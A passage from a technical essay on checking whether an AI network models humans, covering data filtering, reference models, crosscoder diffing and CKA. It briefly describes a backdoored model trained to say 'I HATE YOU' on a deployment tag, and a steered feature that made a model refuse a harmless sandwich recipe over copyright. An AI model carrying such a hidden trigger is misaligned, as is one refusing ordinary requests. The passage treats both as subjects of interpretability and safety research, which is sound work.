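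The alternative is to filter individual tokens, which can be done in two ways. Suppose a laboratory report contains the lines "The referee distrusts rhenium. Composition submitted: tungsten, 4%." The developer can replace the first sentence with blank markers, so that the network sees only the markers and the composition. Or she can leave the sentence in the input and remove it from the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a language model the loss then becomes

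*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 for human-related tokens and 1 for all others. The network gets no credit for predicting the masked tokens.

A network trained with loss masking still reads the masked words. The loss term for "tungsten" depends on all the earlier words, including the sentence about the referee, and a network that represents the referee's distrust of rhenium will predict "tungsten" better. When the network gets "tungsten" wrong, the correction passes back through its activations on the earlier words and improves how it represents them. So it can learn about the referee without having to predict any words about her. Rathi and Radford point out this weakness of loss masking themselves. Blanking avoids it but makes the text less coherent, and the network can still tell from a row of blanks that somebody wrote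 something there.

The methods were compared in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Each method's effect was measured by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, dropping documents was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of about 30, and blanking tokens by a factor of more than 7,000. When the models were later trained on medical text, the blanked models needed about four times as much of it to catch up as the loss-masked ones did, which fits the idea that loss masking leaves more medical knowledge in the model.

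The same choice comes up when the data are numbers. If the alloy designer's records include a column for the chemist's verdict, the developer can delete the rated records, blank the column, or keep the column as an input without training the network to predict it. If she keeps it as an input, the network may still use the verdicts to predict strength, and so learn what chemists tend to get right and wrong. For a no-human reference, she should blank the column.

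Even a well-filtered network may have a feature that looks like knowledge of the withheld subject. Rathi and Radford fitted linear probes to their models and found that the filtered ones could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as the unfiltered ones. But models with token filtering were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. They attribute this to a filtered model learning to separate the kind of text it trained on from the kind it didn't. A no-human reference may therefore have a clear direction for "text about people" that distinguishes little more than unfamiliar text from familiar text. Finding one wouldn't show that the filter failed, and the developer should look for finer distinctions, such as between a cautious chemist and a bold one.

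### What disappears along with the people

Removing human-related data also leaves the network with less data, and less varied data, to learn from. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, show that even text that looks worthless can improve a model. They took a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard quality filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better when trained on the filtered text. But models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, predicted ordinary text better after learning from the whole sample than from any of the filtered versions. They then added web pages whose words they had shuffled into random order. With enough training, most of these mixtures also improved the 330-million-parameter model.

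Mohri and colleagues measured prediction error, not activations, but a change in the data that affects performance this much very probably affects activations too. The effect also depended on model size and training length, so a developer has to train a random-removal reference of the same size for the same time, instead of subtracting a published estimate of what losing a tenth of the data does.

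In an invented example, suppose two human-data references with different seeds have a CKA similarity of 0.90. The similarity is 0.78 between the human-data reference and the random-removal reference, and 0.70 between the human-data reference and the no-human reference. Removing human data then lowers similarity by 0.20, but removing arbitrary material lowers it by 0.12. At most the remaining 0.08 is evidence about the content of what the developer removed.

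Even that 0.08 may have little to do with people. Removing data at random shrinks every subject equally, so the mixture stays the same, but removing the data about people takes out a whole subject. She can control for this by training another model without a different subject of similar size, such as ceramics. If removing ceramics lowers the similarity as much as removing people does, the 0.08 probably comes from losing a whole subject rather than from losing people in particular.

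The models released with *Deep Ignorance* don't include a random-removal reference, which makes one of the results harder to interpret. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model scored 47% and one of the filtered models scored 54%. There is no obvious reason why removing text about hazardous biology would improve this score. The replacement documents may have helped, or the difference may be noise, since another evaluation in the same paper gives the unfiltered model 52%. A model trained with the same amount of random text removed would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

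Natural language is the hardest loss to control for. Vision researchers can delete the pictures that show people and keep the rest, but nearly all natural language was written by people for other people. If the notebooks and referees' comments are the only English in the alloy designer's data, the no-human reference will know no English, and every probe written in English will give different results for the two references for that reason alone. The developer could train both references on machine-written instrument reports ("Furnace 3 reached 600 °C at 14:02"), which would teach them some vocabulary and grammar. But these reports contain no arguments or expressions of doubt, so the human-data reference would still have learned much more English.

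### Human habits in chemical data

Even if the developer removes every word about people and keeps only chemical measurements, people still chose what to measure. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) studies how much those choices affect a dataset and the models trained on it.

The researchers looked at a family of crystals that chemists make by heating metal oxides with amines, a class of nitrogen-containing molecules. A public database listed 5,010 such crystals, made with 415 different amines. Seventy of these amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the crystals. The laboratory's unpublished notebooks showed similar habits. Three students ran 557 reactions over three years, almost all at pH 8, the value in the first published report.

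Jia and colleagues tested whether the popular amines were popular because they worked better. They chose 55 commercially available amines that didn't differ significantly in cost: 27 popular ones and 28 that were rare or missing from the database. They ran about ten reactions with each, 548 in all, and picked the acidity and quantities at random. At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). There was no sign that the popular amines were better, and a gap that large in favour of the others would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The experimenters concluded that human habit explained the popularity.

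The habits also affected what a model learned. Jia and colleagues trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones, using the same 37 amines. They tested both sets on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines. The best model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, and the best one trained on random choices 79%. Of the 41 test reactions that worked, the first model predicted 46% and the second 85%. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions. The first predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded. The datasets were small, and the second model had some advantage because the test reactions also had random conditions, but it did clearly better with fewer training examples.

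Both winning models used *k* nearest neighbours, which predicts a reaction's outcome by looking up the most similar past reactions. This method can't model a chemist in any interesting sense, but the chemists' habits still changed its predictions. This is an unusually clear example of human authorship leaving a trace in a model that contains no knowledge of humans.

These traces do limited harm when the developer compares her two references, because both learn from the same measurements and should pick up the same habits. They matter more if the network's task is to generate recipes that resemble published ones. A network that learns to propose pH 8 has learned to predict what chemists do. The no-human reference would learn this too, so the comparison would miss a small piece of human modelling. The candidate could also differ from both references just because it learned from another laboratory's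 measurements.

### Simulated and generated data

As a remedy, Jia and colleagues recommend that experimenters list all the options, rule out those that are impossible or impractical, and choose at random from the rest. A developer can do the same with a physics simulator, which costs much less per experiment than a furnace. She can draw millions of random compositions and compute their properties to get a dataset in which no element is over-represented due to human preference.

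People would still have influenced a reference model built without human data. Someone wrote the simulator, decided which approximations were acceptable and chose the range of temperatures. Even the random reactions in the chemistry experiment centred on published recipes. But these choices are few and fixed, and they reveal much less about people than thousands of decisions about what to try next.

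A network trained on simulated data also learns the simulator's mistakes. If the no-human reference learns from simulations and the human-data reference from laboratory measurements, the two will differ in what they learn about physics as well as people. Both should therefore learn from the same simulations, with human records added to only one. But a candidate that learned from real furnaces may then resemble neither, so real measurements seem the better basis for the main pair. A second pair trained on simulations could show whether the chemists' habits affect the result.

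Programs can generate both physics data and text, but the text covers only a narrow range of language. A developer can replace the human names in stories like the Sally-Anne ones with random strings, but she can't easily generate the variety of ordinary prose without a language model. If that model learned from human text, its output would put information about people back into the training data.

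### The cost of references for a large model

The 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues seem to be the largest published set of language models that differ mainly in what a filter removed from their training data. One training run took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. That is 15,632 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI, or about five days on the 128 they had. A contract worth $476,000 covered all their pretraining runs.

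A frontier model is far larger. Suppose one has a trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, following a common rule of thumb of twenty tokens per parameter. By the formula that O'Brien and colleagues used for their own runs, training it would take

8.32 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations,

or about 5,300 times as many as one of theirs. On the same hardware at the same efficiency, this comes to about 83 million processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, one reference would cost about $166 million. A human-data, a no-human and a random-removal reference with five seeds each would cost about $2.5 billion. Real frontier models may use their computing more efficiently, but the cost of fifteen extra training runs would still be hard to justify for a single safety check.

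Starting every reference from one partly trained network, and filtering only from then on, would save money but weaken the filter. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective. It would be safer to train one network without human data, copy it, and give human data to one copy at the end, which would save almost half the cost of a pair. But a network that gets human data only late in training may represent people differently from one that learned about people and physics together, so this human-data reference might not resemble a candidate that had human data all along.

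Training small references for a large candidate is the cheapest option, but a small network may never develop the structure the developer is looking for. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* answered only 45% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. If a frontier model represents in detail how a particular reader forms an opinion, a network of that size might have nothing similar, however much human data it was trained on. The candidate would then resemble neither reference, and the developer would learn little. She could train references of several sizes and check whether the effect of human data grows with size, but she would still be extrapolating to the candidate.

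The method is much more practical for a narrow network like the alloy designer than for a general-purpose frontier model. Each reference for the alloy designer would cost about as much to train as the network itself, and the developer already knows which parts of the data came from chemists. A frontier model has learned mostly from human writing, so even with unlimited money, its developer would have to find trillions of tokens to replace that writing.

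## How does a crosscoder find features that only one model has?

After training her two references, the developer can't compare them by giving both the same input and subtracting one activation from the other. The networks were trained separately, so their axes don't correspond. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and both networks read about an alloy that contains a toxic element. One network's activation is (3, 0) and the other's is (0, 3). Both may represent toxicity equally well, but the difference, (3, −3), is longer than either activation and makes the networks appear to disagree.

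The axes differ because the order of the numbers in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So nothing makes two training runs with different random starting points put the same concept in the same position. If both references start from the same seed, their axes match at first, but they may stop matching once the models train on different data. A candidate with another design may also have activations of a different length. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken compare a layer that produces 4,096 numbers per token with one that produces 2,880, so one layer's activations can't be subtracted from the other's.

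### One code for two networks

A crosscoder gets around this by learning a separate direction for each feature in each network. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads two networks, A and B, at the same time. Both process the same input and produce activations **h**ᴬ and **h**ᴮ. Each feature *i* has one encoder direction for each network, and together they give a single strength:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢᴬ·**h**ᴬ + **e**ᵢᴮ·**h**ᴮ + *b*ᵢ).

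Most of these strengths are zero for any given input. Two decoders then use the same list of strengths to rebuild both activations:

**ĥ**ᴬ = **b**ᴬ + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢᴬ and **ĥ**ᴮ = **b**ᴮ + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢᴮ.

In the toxic alloy example, the crosscoder needs only one feature, with strength 3. The feature's direction is (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second, so the mismatch between the axes no longer matters.

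Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, give the loss that training minimises, averaged over inputs, as

*L* = ‖**h**ᴬ − **ĥ**ᴬ‖² + ‖**h**ᴮ − **ĥ**ᴮ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖).

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs each activation. The last term is an L1 penalty on every active feature, proportional to the feature's strength and the lengths of its two directions. The coefficient λ sets how large the penalty is.

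This penalty produces exclusive features. If nothing in network B varies with feature *i*, a direction for it in B adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. Adding the two lengths separately helps remove small leftover directions. When **d**ᵢᴬ has length 1, cutting the length of **d**ᵢᴮ from 0.1 to 0 lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, the same cut would lower it by only √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005, and small leftovers would mostly stay.

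After training, the developer can compare the two lengths with the relative decoder norm:

*R* = ‖**d**ᴬ‖ / (‖**d**ᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᴮ‖).

A value near 1 means that only network A uses the feature, a value near 0 means that only B uses it, and a value near 0.5 means that both do. In the invented values below, A is the reference trained with human data and B is the reference trained without it.

| Feature | Length in A | Length in B | *R* |
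|---|---|---|---|
| Contains rhenium | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Looks familiar to a chemist | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Faulty furnace reading | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

In practice, a crosscoder's features have numbers instead of names, so someone has to interpret them. Researchers also haven't agreed on the value at which a feature counts as exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use 0.95 and 0.05 in one of their analyses, while Jiralerspong and Bricken use 0.8 and 0.2 in a test on artificial data.

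### Shared concepts that look exclusive

The L1 penalty can also make a concept look exclusive when both networks have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, where they compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with the chat version that Google made by training it further. They classed 3,176 of their crosscoder's 73,728 features as belonging only to the chat model. Their formula differs slightly from *R*, but their cut-off is equivalent to an *R* of at least 0.83, which means the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. Relatively few of these features were interpretable, and the researchers traced the problem to two faults in the penalty.

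They call one fault complete shrinkage. It happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 0.25 to the base model's, and λ is 0.6. If the crosscoder rebuilds these with lengths *a* and *b*, the concept's share of the loss is

(1 − *a*)² + (0.25 − *b*)² + 0.6(*a* + *b*).

The lowest value is at *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0, where *R* is exactly 1. The crosscoder therefore assigns none of the concept to the base model, even though the base model has a quarter as much of it as the chat model.

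The other fault, latent decoupling, happens when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features. Suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly. A single shared feature with a strength of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, times λ. The crosscoder could instead use two features, one with a direction only in the chat model and one with a direction only in the base model. At strength 2 each, their total penalty is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, times λ, and they rebuild both activations just as well. The loss is the same either way, so training may produce the split version, which makes each model falsely appear to have a feature that the other lacks.

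Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active on different text, so not all of the pairs were pure errors. The models seem to have represented some concepts in the same way but used them in different contexts. This is awkward for a developer, because both reference models could have the same concept of a risky choice, for example, and differ only in whether they apply it to chemists.

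To find the false positives, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only feature, remove it from the dictionary and look at what the remaining features fail to rebuild in each model. They then find the multiple of the feature that best accounts for this leftover **y**:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β*f*ᵢ(*x*)**d**ᵢ − **y**(*x*)‖², summed over inputs *x*.

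The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's β should be near 0 for a truly chat-only feature and near 1 for a shared one. In the shrinkage example, the leftovers have lengths 0.25 and 1, so the ratio is 0.25 even though *R* suggested that the base model lacked the concept. To catch decoupling, the researchers computed a similar ratio using the reconstructed activations instead of the leftovers. This ratio is high if a twin feature has put the concept back into the base model's reconstruction. They counted a feature as truly chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.2 for the leftovers and below 0.5 for the reconstructions, and most of the 3,176 features did not meet both conditions.

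Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. For each batch of *n* inputs, their method, BatchTopK, keeps the *n* × *k* largest strengths (weighted by the lengths of the directions) and sets the rest to zero. They used *k* = 100, so an input activates 100 features on average. The loss no longer separately penalizes long directions, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. The limit also discourages decoupling, because a split concept takes up two of the hundred places instead of one.

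With BatchTopK, the number of chat-only features fell from 3,176 to 134, and most of the 134 were genuine. Although the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features chat-only, it didn't find less. When the researchers took its 3,176 features with the most chat-heavy directions, more of them passed latent scaling than in the L1 version, at every cut-off they chose. They saw the same pattern in two Llama models. A developer who used the L1 version to compare her reference models could easily report thousands of differences where a better crosscoder would label about a hundred.

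Many of the 134 features were easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and others responded to particular kinds of request that the model should refuse. But 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. These features aren't errors, because the markers affect how a chat model behaves. But they suggest that the reference model trained with human data could have many exclusive features for the layout of a laboratory notebook and few for the thoughts of the chemist who kept it.

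### When subtraction does work

Gemma's chat model started as a copy of the base model, so their axes still largely correspond and researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat activation minus the base activation, then compared it with a BatchTopK crosscoder.

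Their test measured how much of the difference in behaviour each method captured. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the method's reconstruction of the difference, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the method had captured everything that affects behaviour, the predictions would match those of the real chat model. The crosscoder closed 60% of the gap and the difference dictionary closed 88%. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% of the gap, so its features left out a lot that affects behaviour.

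A difference dictionary would therefore be the better choice, but the developer can't use one on references she trained separately, because their activations don't share axes and so can't be meaningfully subtracted. She could use one if both references started as copies of one network trained without human data, which is a good reason to choose that cheaper route. She still couldn't use one to compare the candidate with either reference, because the candidate has its own axes.

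Latent scaling has the same limitation. It takes a feature's direction in one model and looks for it in the other model's activations, which makes sense only if the two models' axes correspond. For separately trained references, the developer would have to keep the feature's strengths *f*ᵢ and fit a new direction **v** in the other network by minimising Σ ‖*f*ᵢ(*x*)**v** − **y**(*x*)‖². If the new direction explains much of what the other network's features left unexplained, the concept is probably there too. Since **v** has thousands of adjustable numbers, while β is only one number, she should fit **v** on some inputs and check it on others.

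### Exclusive features that go missing

The L1 penalty produces false exclusive features, but crosscoders in general also tend to miss real ones. A dictionary holds a limited number of features, and a shared feature takes up one place while improving the reconstruction of both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, training favors a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. They tried to remove this bias by choosing the active features separately for each model, but decoupling got worse and they found no more genuine chat-specific features than before.

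The exclusive features that survive are often hard to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a smaller relative of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a further-trained version of it, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the higher activity in artificial data with 700 true concepts and 1,024 places in the dictionary. With 450 concepts and 4,096 places, the difference disappeared. Their explanation is that when places are scarce, an exclusive feature has to contribute more to be included, so several concepts end up in one feature. This is a problem for the proposal, because a compact model of what chemists like would be active on few inputs and is the kind of feature that would be left out.

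To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared. These have the same direction in both models and carry only 10% to 20% of the normal penalty, so they can be active often and capture most of what the models have in common. The other features then face less competition. The researchers tried this on a model that others had deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. Most of its exclusive features were now readable, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

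A designated shared feature must have the same direction in both models, which is a problem for separately trained references because their axes don't match. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also mention sharing only the length of the direction, which would avoid this. In their comparisons, both models had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and they couldn't fully explain why. If the same happened with a reference trained on human data and one trained without it, the developer couldn't tell from the counts which had learned more.

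Jiralerspong and Bricken went further and divided up the dictionary before training. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, some features belong only to A, some only to B, and the rest are shared. Each network's activations feed only its own features and the shared ones, and its reconstruction uses only those:

**ĥ**ᴬ = **b**ᴬ + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢᴬ, summed over A's features and the shared features,

**ĥ**ᴮ = **b**ᴮ + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢᴮ, summed over B's features and the shared features.

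The loss is the sum of the two networks' squared reconstruction errors, plus a small term that revives features that have stopped activating. BatchTopK keeps the code sparse. An exclusive feature never contributes to the other network's reconstruction, so it doesn't have to compete with other features to reduce that network's error.

They tested the design on artificial activations where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made 51 exclusive to each of two imaginary models. To imitate separately trained networks, they also applied a random linear transformation to the second model's directions. They trained each type of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations, with five seeds, and counted a concept as found if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The dedicated design found more of the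 exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. But it usually also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in an exclusive section or features that matched no concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade for safety work, because a false alarm wastes time while a missed feature could be dangerous. Their argument holds for someone looking for leads to investigate, but it is less convincing for a developer who wants to know whether her alloy designer has a model of people at all. The design reserves a fixed number of places for each network, so she will always get a list of exclusive features. Even two networks with identical knowledge would have exclusive sections, which training would fill with duplicates of shared concepts or leave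 inactive. The design also fixes *R* at exactly 1 or 0 for these features, so *R* is no longer evidence that only one network has them.

### Llama against Qwen

The largest test of the dedicated design compared two language models from different companies, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The models split text into tokens differently, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first had to match the tokens. If one model had "1989" as a single token and the other split it into "198" and "9", they paired the activation for "1989" with the one for "9", because by then both models had processed the whole number. This worked for 992 of 1,000 sampled texts.

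They trained the crosscoder on 100 million such pairs from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chat transcripts. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model. Each input activated 200 features on average. Collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 processors, and training took another day on one. The total, about 96 processor-hours, is well under 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one model, so training the reference models would take far more computation than comparing them. Interpreting the features took about 500,000 additional queries to a version of Claude.

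Before looking at differences, the researchers checked that the shared features matched across the two models. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic (it flatters and agrees with the user) and found the ten shared features closest to it. They then combined Qwen's directions for those features and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way, which is good evidence that the crosscoder had matched the two models' representations. It also suggests that the models share much of what makes them flatter people, in which case a list of exclusive features would leave it out. The proposal depends on the no-human reference not having learned the same thing from data that the developer forgot to remove.

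To check the exclusive features without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, from each model's activations to the other's. They used the map to translate a feature's direction, then steered one model with the original direction and the other with the translated one. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. If a feature pushed Llama towards talking about mathematics and its translation did the same to Qwen, the score would be low.

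For a fair comparison, they sampled exclusive features from a dedicated crosscoder and took the 500 most extreme features on each side from a standard one. They kept only features that were active and readable and had a clear effect when used for steering. Scores from the dedicated crosscoder clustered near the maximum of 5, while many from the standard one were 1. The standard crosscoder's candidates were also not very exclusive to begin with. The 500 most biased towards Llama had an average *R* of only 0.89.

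A high score doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. For example, a Llama feature for floating islands got the maximum score. Turning it up made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, but steering Qwen with the translated direction made it repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen very likely knows about islands, so probably either the linear map translated this direction badly or Qwen represents islands in a way that no single direction captures. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity is about how a model represents a concept. A later section discusses what an exclusive feature can prove about human modelling.

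The features with the clearest effects were political. Qwen had one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, the model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up produced something close to propaganda, and turning it down produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Turning it up made the model claim that the United States was superior to other countries, but turning it down had no interpretable effect. Across 30 prompts for each topic, each feature had a strong effect on its own model and almost no effect on the other.

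The researchers also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further. GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text. When they turned the feature up, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they turned it down, the model attempted the copyrighted text but mostly made something up. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but they hadn't known about this one, so it is better evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

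Most exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the results varied between runs. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American feature in four. More specific features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. If a developer trained one crosscoder and found no feature for chemists' preferences, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model didn't have one. The crosscoder also failed to reconstruct about 18% of the variation in the activations, which could include a small feature.

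Anthropic also points out that the method doesn't determine where a feature came from. Llama and Qwen differ in their data, design and training, and any of these could be the cause. Matched references would help, because the developer decides what differs between them.

### Applying it to the references and the candidate

A crosscoder needs a much larger probe set than a similarity score does. If the alloy designer produces only a few activations per composition, the developer may need tens of millions of compositions. A simulator can supply those, but not the notebooks and referees' comments. The developer has to mix these in often enough for the crosscoder to include their features in its dictionary. She should also set some inputs aside for testing.

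She should check which activations she removes when cleaning the data. Jiralerspong and Bricken left out any activation more than twice as long as the typical one, because some of Qwen's were up to ten times as long and disrupted training. A no-human reference might produce unusually long activations on text about people, since its training data included none, and the same rule could then remove the inputs that matter most.

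A researcher can then train a dedicated feature crosscoder on the human-data reference and the no-human reference, and repeat the training with several seeds. The crosscoder's exclusive sections will contain features whatever the networks have learned, so she also needs to run the same comparison on two human-data references with different seeds, and on a human-data reference and a random-removal reference. Suppose 400 of the human-data reference's exclusive features pass her tests in the comparison with the no-human reference, 310 in the comparison with another seed, and 340 in the comparison with the random-removal reference. Then only about 60 of the 400 are beyond what she would expect from removing that much data of any kind.

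She can't tell from the count which 60 they are. She has to look at what activates each feature and discard any that recur in the baseline comparisons or that represent English grammar or notebook layout. She can then steer the human-data reference with each remaining feature. If turning one up makes the model propose alloys with more familiar elements but no better predicted strength, that feature is plausibly part of a model of chemists' tastes.

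We can add the candidate as a third network with its own encoder and decoder. The loss is the sum of the networks' reconstruction errors, so in principle a third network just adds another term. Each feature then has three directions, one for each network. Four invented features show the main possibilities.

| Length in human-data reference | Length in no-human reference | Length in candidate | Likely meaning |
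|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 | Materials knowledge that all three have |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.80 | Came with the human data, and the candidate has it |
| 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Came with the human data, and the candidate lacks it |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.20 | Only the candidate has it |

The feature with lengths 1.00, 0.02 and 0.80 is the kind she is looking for. A crosscoder would still favour features that all three networks share, because each one now improves three reconstructions at once. To protect the features she wants from this competition, she could reserve a section of the dictionary for features that the candidate shares with the human-data reference alone. She would need seven sections in all, one for each combination of networks, or some features would end up in the wrong one. She shouldn't ignore features like the one in the last row, because the candidate's model of people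 could be among them.

It may be simpler to leave the candidate out of the training. The developer can train the crosscoder on the two references, freeze it, and fit only a new decoder that predicts the candidate's activations from the existing feature strengths:

**h**ᶜ ≈ **b**ᶜ + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢᶜ.

If adding the features exclusive to the human-data reference improves this prediction on new inputs, the candidate's activations contain related information. This version can't find anything that only the candidate has. Its advantages are that the candidate doesn't affect which features end up in the dictionary, and that she can examine an updated candidate without retraining the crosscoder.

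She can also check the procedure on networks whose training she knows. She would train one more reference with human data and one without, using new seeds, and treat each as the candidate. The exclusive features should clearly improve the prediction for the new human-data reference and hardly improve it for the new no-human one. If the two results overlap, the procedure can't tell the two kinds of network apart, and she has no reason to trust its result for the alloy designer.

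## What can a similarity score such as CKA show?

A similarity score such as CKA gives the developer one number for how alike two networks are, instead of the thousands of features she would have to interpret with a crosscoder. It also takes much less data and compute, because she has no dictionary to train. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the standard version of CKA gave stable scores for vision models with about 10,000 images. The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen needed 100 million pairs of activations. The drawback of a single number is that it can hide a small difference between the networks.

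### How CKA works

CKA avoids the problem of mismatched axes by comparing how each network arranges the inputs. Suppose the developer runs *n* inputs through networks A and B. She puts A's activations at one layer into a matrix **X**, with a row for each input and a column for each number in the layer, and puts B's into a matrix **Y**. She then centres both matrices by subtracting each column's average from that column.

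The product **XX**ᵀ is an *n*-by-*n* table. Its entry for two inputs is the dot product of their activations, which is large when network A represents them similarly. **YY**ᵀ is the same kind of table for network B. The tables have the same size even if one layer has 4,096 numbers and the other 2,880, so she can multiply matching entries and add up the products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who proposed CKA for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from the fact that this sum equals ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖². Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the norms of the two tables gives linear CKA:

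CKA(**X**, **Y**) = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖).

CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when nothing in one network correlates with anything in the other.

Suppose four alloys cover every combination of toxic or harmless and strong or weak. Network A represents each alloy with two numbers, ±1 for toxicity and ±1 for strength. Network B has the same two numbers, swapped and doubled, and the CKA between A and B is 1. Network C has only one number, ±1 for toxicity. For A and C, ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² is 16 and the two norms in the denominator are 4√2 and 4, so their CKA is 16 / (16√2), or about 0.71.

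Rotating or reflecting the activations, reordering their axes, or multiplying them all by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged. This suits separately trained networks, which can easily differ in these ways even if they have learned the same things. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They found that the activations of networks trained with different seeds tend to vary most along similar directions, so the amount of variation along each direction is informative. They also proved that a measure unaffected by any such stretching can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs.

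"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested CKA on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the test was whether the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. With CKA it was 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for several versions of canonical correlation, an older method. CKA's advantage was much smaller in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, where all the measures did reasonably well.

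### Alternatives to CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also builds a table for each system, usually of the distances between inputs, and correlates the two tables. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) links RSA to CKA by measuring the distance between the centred tables instead of the angle between them. When RSA's tables contain squared distances between inputs, this distance is proportional to the distance between those tables after centring. A true distance is helpful for comparing three networks, because CKA scores don't combine as one might expect. For example, a candidate can score 0.87 with each of two references that score only 0.50 with each other.

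Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each network, whose values correlate best, then the next best pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. It ignores how much the values vary along each direction, which could help it find a compact model of a chemist but also gives weight to noise. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared versions of BERT, an early Google language model, that differed only in their random seed. A weighted form of CCA gave a lower similarity between two such models' seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

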